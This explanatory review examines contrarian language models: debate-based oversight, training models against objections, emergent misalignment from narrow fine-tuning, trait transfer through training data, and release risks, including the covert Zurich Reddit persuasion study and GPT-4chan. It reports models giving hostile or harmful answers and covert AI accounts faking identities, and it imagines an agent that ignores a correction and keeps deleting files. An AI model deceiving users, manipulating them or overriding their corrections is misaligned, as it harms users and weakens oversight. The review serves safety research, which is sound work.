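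Next, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model to choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side that matched the judge's outlook, but rarely departed from their own beliefs when given no description of the judge.

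An opponent did not reliably discourage this pandering. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they were the only adviser, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. Assigning the sides prevents both debaters from choosing the judge's favourite and leaving the judge without the case against it.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and was told to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they defended a side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, it rated the ones against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

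Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt whether this carries over to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' beliefs. When both debaters submitted their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Language models learn from similar material and probably share many moral views, so the judge would often have preferred the side a debater believed. A good argument for the other side could then be rated higher and still lose. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that sincerity itself makes a debater more persuasive.

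Research on human groups gives more direct evidence that sincerity matters. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really disagreed with the group to three versions of a devil's advocate, who was assigned to disagree. The real dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part. Users who know a model always disagrees could dismiss its objections for the same reason.

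An assigned objector can still be useful, depending on what it challenges. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model challenge either an AI system's recommendation or the majority opinion in a group of people. They found some evidence that challenging the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately. The experiment did not include a sincere dissenter, so it can't show whether one would have worked better.

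### Letting the two sides give way

If a judge can't tell which of two experts is right, it may be better to let the experts resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and kept the 620 on which exactly one model in the pair was right.

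In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model listed the points of conflict, said which side had the stronger argument on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other. The exchange stopped when the models agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then gave the final answer.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
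|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after hearing each expert separately | 57.0% |
| The judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger expert's answer | 64.6% |

Debate did worse than hearing from each expert separately, so the rebuttals may have confused the judges more than they helped. The last row shows that a judge who knew which expert was stronger could have beaten disagreement resolution by always trusting that expert. But the method did more than pass on the stronger expert's answer. When Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 16 points.

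A simplified version of their analysis explains why weak judges benefit most:

accuracy ≈ *P*(both experts end up right) + *q* · *P*(they still disagree),

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right one of two competing answers. In a debate nobody can change sides, so the experts always still disagree and accuracy equals *q*. For a judge who can't follow the arguments, that is about 50%. In disagreement resolution, the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the result hardly depended on the judge. The advantage disappeared with more capable judges. When GPT-4o and Claude were the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, while the two stronger groups of judges did about three points better with debate.

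An oversight method has a serious drawback if it makes the judge unimportant. The judge accepted the experts' shared answer more than 99% of the time, so the judge would almost always accept a wrong answer that both experts agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and argue that dishonest experts would undermine debate too. But a debate at least gives the judge an objection to consider.

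The researchers also tested whether agreeable experts would make the judge less accurate. One prompt told an expert to make the other party feel validated and to avoid contradicting it directly. An anti-sycophancy prompt told the expert to state disagreement plainly when the other party was wrong or uncertain and to explain why, which again describes a model that disagrees selectively. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o and Claude in turn. The judge got between 84 and 86 of 126 questions right in all four cases, compared with 85 when neither expert had a special prompt.

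That effect is much weaker than Yao and colleagues' worst combinations would suggest. The procedure may have limited the damage, since even a sycophantic expert had to list every conflict and say who had the better argument. The test had 126 questions, so it could also have missed an effect of a few points.

### Training a model against its own objections

A contrarian can also be useful as an opponent during training. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes a method called self-disagreement. A model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, the same model acts as a prompted contrarian, with instructions to argue against that answer even if it seems correct. The model then returns to its original role, says whether the contrarian's answer is right, and commits to its own final answer.

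Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its part in this exchange, using questions whose answers a program can check. Leaving out penalties for badly formatted replies, the reward is

*R* = *c*₁ + 0.4*c*ᵥ + β*c*₂ − 0.5*a* − 0.5*s*

where:

- *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 if the first and final answers are right, and 0 otherwise.
- *c*ᵥ is 1 if the model correctly judges whether the objector's answer is right.
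- *a* is 1 if the model abandons a right answer.
- *s* is 1 if the model refuses a correct challenge and ends up wrong.
- β is 2 if the first answer and the objector's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

The objector earns no reward, so training doesn't directly teach it to make its objections easier to answer.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in this way, then tested them on 327 questions against 17 challengers, 15 of them outside models. The challengers made arguments rather than just expressing doubt, and they could be right or wrong.

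| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Ended up right after a correct challenge to a wrong answer | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

The last column measures how well a model distinguishes right challenges from wrong ones. If *h* is the rate in the first column of results and *y* the rate in the second, the measure is

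[*h* / (1 − *h*)] · [*y* / (1 − *y*)].

A model that switched equally often after correct and incorrect challenges would score 1. Both models improved on this measure, so they became more selective about when to switch. But they also became more likely to reject correct challenges, and now rejected nearly half of them.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often challengers are wrong. Among cases where exactly one side is right, the rates in the table imply that the trained model is more accurate than the original when the challenger is wrong more than about 46% of the time for Qwen and about 37% for Gemma. The share of wrong challengers in the test was above both thresholds, and overall accuracy after a challenge rose with training from 63.5% to 75.8% for Qwen and from 52.1% to 67.4% for Gemma.

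Training the models only to answer correctly improved their first answers but not their decisions about when to change them.

To test whether the objections needed any content, Abbasloo and Cheng trained another version of Qwen against a fixed, paragraph-long objection that the solution lacked rigour and might contain "a subtle oversight", without naming one. On nine public benchmarks, this version's accuracy after a challenge was 2.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. The gain was 5.9 points with full self-disagreement and 5.1 points with objections from a larger model, Qwen3 14B, so a stronger opponent brought no extra benefit.

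Empty opposition therefore gave a third to a half of the benefit. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the objections' content, because the fixed paragraph never proposed an answer. The model trained on it was never given a correct challenge, so it couldn't learn when to accept one.

Training can shift the balance between holding firm and giving way. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, Qwen kept its right answers 5.3 percentage points less often and accepted correct challenges 6.5 percentage points more often. A debate judge needs a similar ability to tell sound objections from unsound ones, but Abbasloo and Cheng did not test their models as judges. Their training also requires answers that a program can check, while debate is meant for questions whose answers are harder to check.

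## What else changes when a model is trained to disagree?

A model trained to disagree about one topic will probably disagree more about others. One small experiment with contrarian training data suggests this, and larger studies have shown that sycophancy spreads from one topic to another. Nobody has tested whether a contrarian model would also become dishonest or malicious. It might, because models trained to state things they don't believe have later given harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on rude language has had milder effects.

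### Fruit, films and politics

A small 2026 experiment tested whether a model could learn to be contrarian only toward certain people. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on about 4,000 examples. In each one, the system prompt gave the model a favourite fruit. The user liked or disliked that fruit, then asked about a claim in politics or language research. The training reply sided with the user on the claim if their tastes matched and took the other side if they clashed. The researchers chose fruit so that the model's safety training wouldn't interfere.

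Qwen3 14B wrote these replies itself and was much more successful at agreeing than disagreeing. It produced usable replies 95.4% of the time when told to agree with users about politics, but only 39.0% of the time when told to disagree about language research.

For the main test, the researchers replaced fruit with film genres and used questions about philosophy. The trained model agreed with users about as often as the original model did, whether or not the users shared its taste in films. The test changed both the preference and the subject, so it can't show which change kept the rule from applying. It also used only 100 questions for each kind of user.

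In a version of the training more relevant to contrarian models, three quarters of the replies disagreed with the user. The model didn't learn the rule about fruit, but it became less agreeable in general. On the philosophy questions, its agreement fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste in films, and from 72.0% to 67.0% with users who didn't. The smaller drop could easily be noise. A model that ignored users' views would probably agree with them about half the time, so this one still leaned toward the user and wasn't a true contrarian.

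The researchers also trained the model to withhold help from users with the wrong taste in fruit, using 6,000 helpful replies and 6,000 evasive ones. This rule did sometimes carry over to politics. In one example, the prompt described the model as a strong supporter of the Democrats and the user as a Republican. When the user asked for the smallest prime number ending in 5, the model noted that 5 is prime and ends in 5, then said it didn't know. The effect disappeared when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics. The researchers read examples instead of counting them, so it's unclear how often the rule carried over.

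Both experiments used one model of one size. They suggest that it's easier to make a model less agreeable with everybody than to make it disagreeable with one group. This slightly reduces the concern about models that discriminate by political party, but it also means that disagreement may be hard to confine to one subject.

### From one topic to the next

Sycophancy spreads between topics very readily. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other topics, such as finance and sport. They did the same with unsafe advice. If *p* is how often a model shows the trait on the topic it was trained on, and *q* is how often it does so on another topic, their results fit the line

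Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, much as the logit does. For sycophancy the line was close to *q* = *p*, so a model that was sycophantic in 80% of its legal answers would be sycophantic in about 80% of its financial ones. Unsafe advice usually spread less.

Mukherjee and colleagues could do little to limit the spread of sycophancy. Changing the learning rate or the length of training generally made the trait spread less only when the model also learned it less well. Among models that had learned the same trait equally well, updating only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but had almost no effect on the spread of sycophancy.

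They didn't test a contrarian model. Contrarian behaviour would probably spread across topics in a similar way, because opposing a user and flattering one both require recognising what the user thinks, and that skill isn't tied to a topic. But contrarian training has to reverse a habit that ordinary models already have, whereas sycophantic training strengthens it.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to play evil, sycophantic or hallucinating characters in one field and tested them in others, including health and car maintenance. The sycophantic and hallucinating characters carried over much more strongly than the evil one.

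A model trained to disagree only when appropriate might still disagree when it isn't. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on replies that were right for their context, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the share of bad replies rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. By the same logic, a model trained to attack arguments in a debating exercise might also attack the reasoning of someone describing a bereavement.

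### Emergent misalignment

More seriously, contrarian training could affect behaviour unrelated to disagreement. Other kinds of training have had side effects like this. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the replies contained security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

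Researchers don't fully understand why training a model to misbehave on one task can make it misbehave more generally. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution, and so may be easier to learn.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and mostly in the largest ones. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on 200 harmless examples afterwards was enough to suppress it.

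The apparent purpose of the behaviour also matters. Betley and colleagues didn't see emergent misalignment when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code. The same might be true of disagreement. If users in the training data ask for a devil's advocate, their requests give the model an innocent explanation for its objections. A model trained to contradict people for no visible reason might instead learn that it is hostile to them. Nobody has compared the two, though doing so would take few resources.

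### Arguing for what the model disbelieves

Disagreement is most likely to cause problems when the user is right about a fact, because a contrarian model then has to argue for something false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training a model to do this can cause emergent misalignment even when the falsehoods are harmless.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. One of the mildest trivia answers put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. The model kept most of its general ability, and on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher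 probability to the true answers than to the false ones it had learned to write.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the gap between what the model states and what it believes drives the misalignment. But answers that are harder to believe are also more absurd, and absurdity could have its own effect. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by using the same false fact in two ways. The researchers invented a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events. They created one set of training replies by instructing a model to assert that outcome, and another by describing a coherent world in which it had happened. Models trained on the second set believed the falsehood more deeply, and for 11 of the 12 events they were less misaligned.

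Screening the training data would not have revealed the danger. Two automated filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, but at least 76% in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

A contrarian that insists on Sydney when the user correctly says Canberra resembles the first set more than the second, since nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to believe its claim. But the risk may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a contrarian tells the truth whenever the user is wrong, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers in the data. Training only on matters of judgment, such as whether to take the train or the plane, should avoid most of the falsehoods. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't known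 whether DPO would have the same effect.

### Rude and hostile training data

Researchers have trained models on rude text in a few experiments. None of these experiments involved training a model to oppose its users, but they help show what effects a disagreeable tone can have by itself.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual replies rewritten to include swearing. Two other models checked the rewrites and removed any that insulted the reader or changed the facts. The trained model was still rude to users, and when one wrote that they felt bored, it swore at them and demanded to know what they were bored with.

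An automated judge rated many of the model's answers as badly misaligned. The experimenter read the 75 with the worst ratings and found 10 clearly malicious and two selfish. The comparison model, trained on the polite originals, gave no malicious answers. But most of the low ratings were due to the model's swearing, which the judge's instructions explicitly allowed. Misalignment tests of contrarian models could have the same problem, because an automated judge may mark down a harmless answer for being unpleasant.

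The experimenter, megasilverfist, later compared the internal signals of several misaligned models and found that they fell into distinct clusters (*megasilverfist's shortform*). If that is right, a model trained on rudeness isn't just a weaker version of one trained on insecure code. In a similar test, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* trained a GPT model on harmless answers full of toilet humour. The model occasionally gave dangerous replies, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products.

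Training on an unpleasant character has larger effects than training on unpleasant language. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on the most extreme answer to every item in questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. These traits share a core that includes low agreeableness. The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas in which the harmful action had no good justification. Models trained on all three traits together, using only about 140 items in total, endorsed the harm 44.3% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. They also told more lies for their own gain.

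This probably overstates the danger of a contrarian. The questionnaires include items about manipulating people and not caring about them, and the three traits share dishonesty as well as low agreeableness, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of low agreeableness. But *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) found that models simulating a disagreeable personality, without any of the darker traits, also produced more biased and toxic text.

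All this suggests that the safest contrarian to train is a polite one, though how much politeness would help is unknown.

### Disagreeable users, warm assistants

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training on conversations with disagreeable users made models better at resisting harmful requests. The assistant's replies stayed warm and calm in the main version of the method, so the study is not evidence that a disagreeable assistant is safer.

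Cheung and Yang wanted to make models warm without weakening their safety. They had GPT-4o rewrite a collection of real conversations in three ways. The first version changed only the assistant's replies, making them warmer with the method Ibrahim and colleagues had used. The second changed only the users' messages, making them blunt and sceptical. For example, "Could you help me with a cover letter?" might become "Write me a cover letter, and skip the padding." The third combined blunt user messages with warm replies meant to defuse tension.

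They trained four small models on each version and gave them 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies only | Blunt users only | Blunt users and warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

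The paired version did better than warm replies alone in all four models, but SmolLM and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before training. Changing only the users' messages gave the lowest compliance rates in three of the four models, but it did little to make the models warmer, and Qwen and Mistral became slightly colder than before training. The paired version made all four models warmer. On a separate set of harmful prompts, many of which used tricks to get around a model's safeguards, the paired version did better than warm replies alone in three models and worse in Qwen (37.7% against 32.1%).

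Cheung and Yang admit their choice of trait was partly circular. They picked low agreeableness because, in a pilot study of ten personality types, it gave Llama 3.1 8B the best score on the same kind of harmful requests they later used in the main experiment. They therefore ask readers to rely mainly on the other three models. But Llama was the only model in which the paired version's advantage over warm replies on the 300 requests stayed statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

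The results have other possible explanations. Cheung and Yang didn't train a model on the original conversations for comparison. The version with blunt users differs from the warm version in both the users' messages and the replies, so its better scores may come from leaving the replies alone. For the paired version, they told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests where necessary, which could have improved safety whatever the users were like. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", as compliance, so a model that has learned to apologise to angry people might score well because its apologies are counted as refusals.

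If the effect is real, it probably means that a model can practise staying calm and holding its ground with difficult people, which would be useful for a selective model. A contrarian would instead need training with disagreement in the assistant's replies, which the study didn't include.

### Traits that pass through neutral data

A contrarian model could also affect models that nobody intended to make contrarian. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can pass between models through seemingly neutral preference data.

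They searched the dataset for obvious examples that might explain the transfer. Only 11 conversations (0.004%) involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant did not abandon a right answer to please the user in any of them. The data also did not favour agreement with mistakes, since a reply that endorsed a user's false premise was preferred only 10.6% of the time when the other reply did not endorse it. Yet training on a random sample of 75,000 pairs raised sycophancy as much as training on the full dataset.

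Six related methods that, like DPO, contrast good replies with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. The transfer also occurred across model families, since Qwen models wrote the replies in the original data and the student was an OLMo model.

The best predictor of the student's sycophancy was

ln(*s*₊ / *s*₋),

where *s*₊ is how often the writer of the preferred replies abandons correct answers under pushback, and *s*₋ is the same rate for the writer of the rejected ones. If the two writers do so 20% and 5% of the time, the value is about 1.4. Swapping the labels makes it −1.4. This fits the earlier result that swapping the labels in the original data left a student that almost never gave in, so resistance to users can pass through neutral data as easily as sycophancy.

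A contrarian model should very rarely abandon correct answers. If it wrote the preferred replies in a student model's training data, the student would probably become harder to persuade, even if every conversation was about recipes. If a researcher instead used the contrarian's replies as the rejected examples, the student could become more sycophantic, which is the problem contrarian models are supposed to help study.

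It is less certain what the student would inherit, because Blank and colleagues tested only whether models abandoned right answers. Their resistant student might be selective, stubborn or contrarian. They did not include a contrarian writer or test how models responded to users who were right, and their students had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. But if a contrarian's habit of opposing correct users can spread this way, checking the training data for disagreement wouldn't reveal it.

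## What are the risks of releasing a contrarian model?

A contrarian model can talk people out of things they know, and it can reach people who never agreed to argue with it. The severity of these risks depends largely on how researchers release the model, because they can stop a supervised study within minutes but can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

In one of the two best-documented cases, researchers secretly used AI, mostly prompted models, to challenge people's opinions on Reddit. In the other, a YouTuber trained a model on posts from a hateful message board and let anyone download it. Neither case involved a model trained to oppose its users.

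### Four kinds of release

| Release | Who might come to harm | What the researchers can undo |
|---|---|---|
| A paper with prompts only | Anyone a reader tries the prompts on | Very little, though companies can block the behaviour in models they host |
| A supervised study with consenting participants | The participants, and people they pass false claims to | Most of it: they can end the session, correct the claims and delete the model |
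| A labelled public chatbot | Any user, including children and people in distress | They can shut it down, but can't find everyone who used it |
| Open weights | Users of anything built on the model, including people who don't know what it is | They can remove the download page, but not the copies |

Publishing a paper with prompts adds little risk, because anyone can write "disagree with whatever I say" without reading it. The risk increases most when researchers release the model's weights instead of only hosting a chatbot, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the label, the age limit and the off switch that the researchers would otherwise control.

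### How disagreement could hurt people

Suppose a user writes, "I know I shouldn't take ibuprofen with my blood thinner." A contrarian model would say that the combination is fine, even though it can cause serious bleeding. Ordinary models make most of their mistakes on difficult questions, but a contrarian model is wrong whenever the user is right, even on easy questions. If a doctor is right in 95% of their factual statements, a model that contradicts all of them will be wrong 95% of the time.

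Models can persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model prompted to argue for or against it. When the prompts allowed lying, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People also reported more trust in AI after a model argued for the theory than after one argued against it. It's probably harder to talk someone out of a fact they are sure of, but the experiments didn't test that.

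A contrarian model could discourage users in distress from seeking help. Someone who writes "I'm a burden to everyone" may benefit from being contradicted, but the model will also oppose them if they next write "I think I should call my doctor".

A contrarian could also argue with thousands of strangers at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because they produced more information faster. A contrarian could be used for harassment even if it persuaded no one. By politely disputing everything one person posts, it could drive that person off a website without writing any abusive messages.

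However, hidden persuasion may be less powerful than it sounds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned some of 3,160 participants to a covertly contrarian chatbot, which argued against their view of one economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. This is more reassuring for politics, where one remark rarely matters much, than for medicine, where one wrong answer can be enough to cause harm.

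Contrarian replies could also end up in other models' training data. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. A few thousand comments would probably have little effect in such a large collection. Contrarian behaviour is more likely to spread through a developer who downloads a contrarian model without realising what it is and uses it to write training examples. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on those examples could pick up some of the contrarian's resistance to users, even if the examples contain no disagreement.

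The risks are even greater if the model is an agent, which can take actions such as deleting files or sending emails. A user can ignore a chatbot that won't accept correction. But if an agent is clearing out a folder and the user writes "I think that's the wrong one", a contrarian agent might treat this as an opinion to oppose and keep deleting. A stubborn agent might also keep deleting. A model trained only to dispute opinions might still obey a direct order to stop, but people often phrase corrections as opinions, so it would be unwise to rely on the model to tell them apart.

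### The secret accounts on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post a view they hold, and others try to change it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post, and a poster who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich joined in with AI-powered accounts and told nobody. The forum's rules in effect made these accounts contrarian, because they had to oppose something in every post they answered. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions:

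- The generic version saw only the post. It used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
- The personalised version used the same models but also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had inferred these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- The "community aligned" version was a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

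The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in all, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. These figures probably overstate how persuasive the arguments were. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared. Some comments also included invented personal experiences, so readers may have been persuaded by fake evidence, such as a survivor's testimony, rather than by the argument.

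The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. In late April, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told the forum in *META*, a post listing accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments authorised by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

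According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee had already called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did neither.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that posters on this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. The researchers had a reason to want a field experiment, because they couldn't learn from a downloaded copy whether a live poster changes their mind. But they could have recruited posters who agreed in advance that some replies might come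 from an AI. The posters' requests for opposing arguments were also addressed to other people, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI.

People also disagreed about how much harm the study did. The university at first described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, thought the study had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Debriefing individual posters would not restore that trust.

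The researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit removed the accounts and their comments, and that its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands". In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers were responsible. The draft was hard to withdraw because Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

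The draft says no forum user ever raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. A platform may therefore be able to detect covert contrarians that its users can't.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, presented GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned the model on /pol/, a 4chan message board where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The training data contained 134.5 million posts (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). The model learned to imitate the board's users, which made it hostile but not contrarian.

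Kilcher connected the model to ten bots, which posted about 30,000 messages on the board over two days, roughly a tenth of everything posted there. Users grew suspicious because the bots posted so much and some of their posts were empty. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher removed his.

He also published the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Its model card, a document describing the model, included a warning about hate speech and advice against real-world use without strict limits. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that people downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access. By then, several people had posted copies elsewhere.

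Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent on a forum with many underage users. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Oakden-Rayner objected mainly to the free access and saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports that Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed unrestricted deployment but thought it unfair to aim a public letter at one independent researcher.

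Kilcher called the project a prank and said that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language. He asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm, or at least a likely one that existing models couldn't cause. He also pointed out that he hadn't released the code for the bots.

His demand for a concrete instance of harm is too strict, because the harm from hateful posts is spread over many readers. One critic compared it to a polluter asking which case of lung cancer he had caused. His point about existing models is stronger, because GPT-J, the model he started from, was already public. Anyone with enough skill could have fine-tuned it on the same posts, though a finished model saves them that work.

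Kilcher also said that GPT-4chan had research value because it scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The Gradient notes that on the multiple-choice version, GPT-4chan and the models it beat all did worse than random guessing. A model could therefore raise its score just by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly.

### Argumentative modes from companies

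Companies have offered modes that challenge users, but have named them after a personality rather than a rule. In January 2026, Microsoft launched a mode called Real Talk worldwide in its Copilot assistant. Windows Latest (2026) described it as offering alternative views and pushing back. Microsoft withdrew it within about two months, telling Windows Latest that it had always been an experiment and that Microsoft would apply the lessons to Copilot more broadly. A Microsoft support page lists modes for quick answers, study and search, among others, but none for disagreement.

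Some people missed Copilot's Real Talk mode after it was removed. *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot* (Round Cat Rawlins, 2026) praised the mode for exposing logical flaws and questioning its own assumptions. A contrarian model wouldn't question its own assumptions, so Real Talk seems to have been closer to a model that disagrees selectively.

In 2025, the voice feature of xAI's chatbot Grok included personalities called "Conspiracy", "Unlicensed Therapist" and "Unhinged". The Decoder describes a demonstration in which "Unhinged" insulted a user who kept interrupting it, though the name is a fair warning about tone. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one persona's prompt included an instruction to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. "Conspiracy" is a poor label for a chatbot with that prompt, since users could reasonably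 expect it to discuss the theories without trying to convert them.

A contrarian chatbot would need a blunter label, such as "This chatbot will disagree with you even when you are right." Even that would help only the people who read it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read a text labelled as AI-generated reported that it had mentioned a source. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues attached to a sycophantic chatbot also did little to reduce its influence.

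### Should researchers publish the weights?

The best reason to release a contrarian model is to help other teams replicate findings made with it. The same recipe can produce quite different models, as it did for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, so a team that follows a published recipe may end up with a different contrarian model. If its results differ from the original ones, nobody will know whether the first finding was wrong or the second model was unusual.

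Releasing a contrarian model would also help designers of sycophancy benchmarks, who could use it to check whether their questions include enough cases where the user is right.

Withholding a contrarian model's weights may not protect anyone if a prompt can make an ordinary model behave the same way. In the Zurich experiment, generic replies from ordinary models earned deltas almost twice as often as replies from the fine-tuned model, so keeping the fine-tuned model private would have prevented little of the deception.

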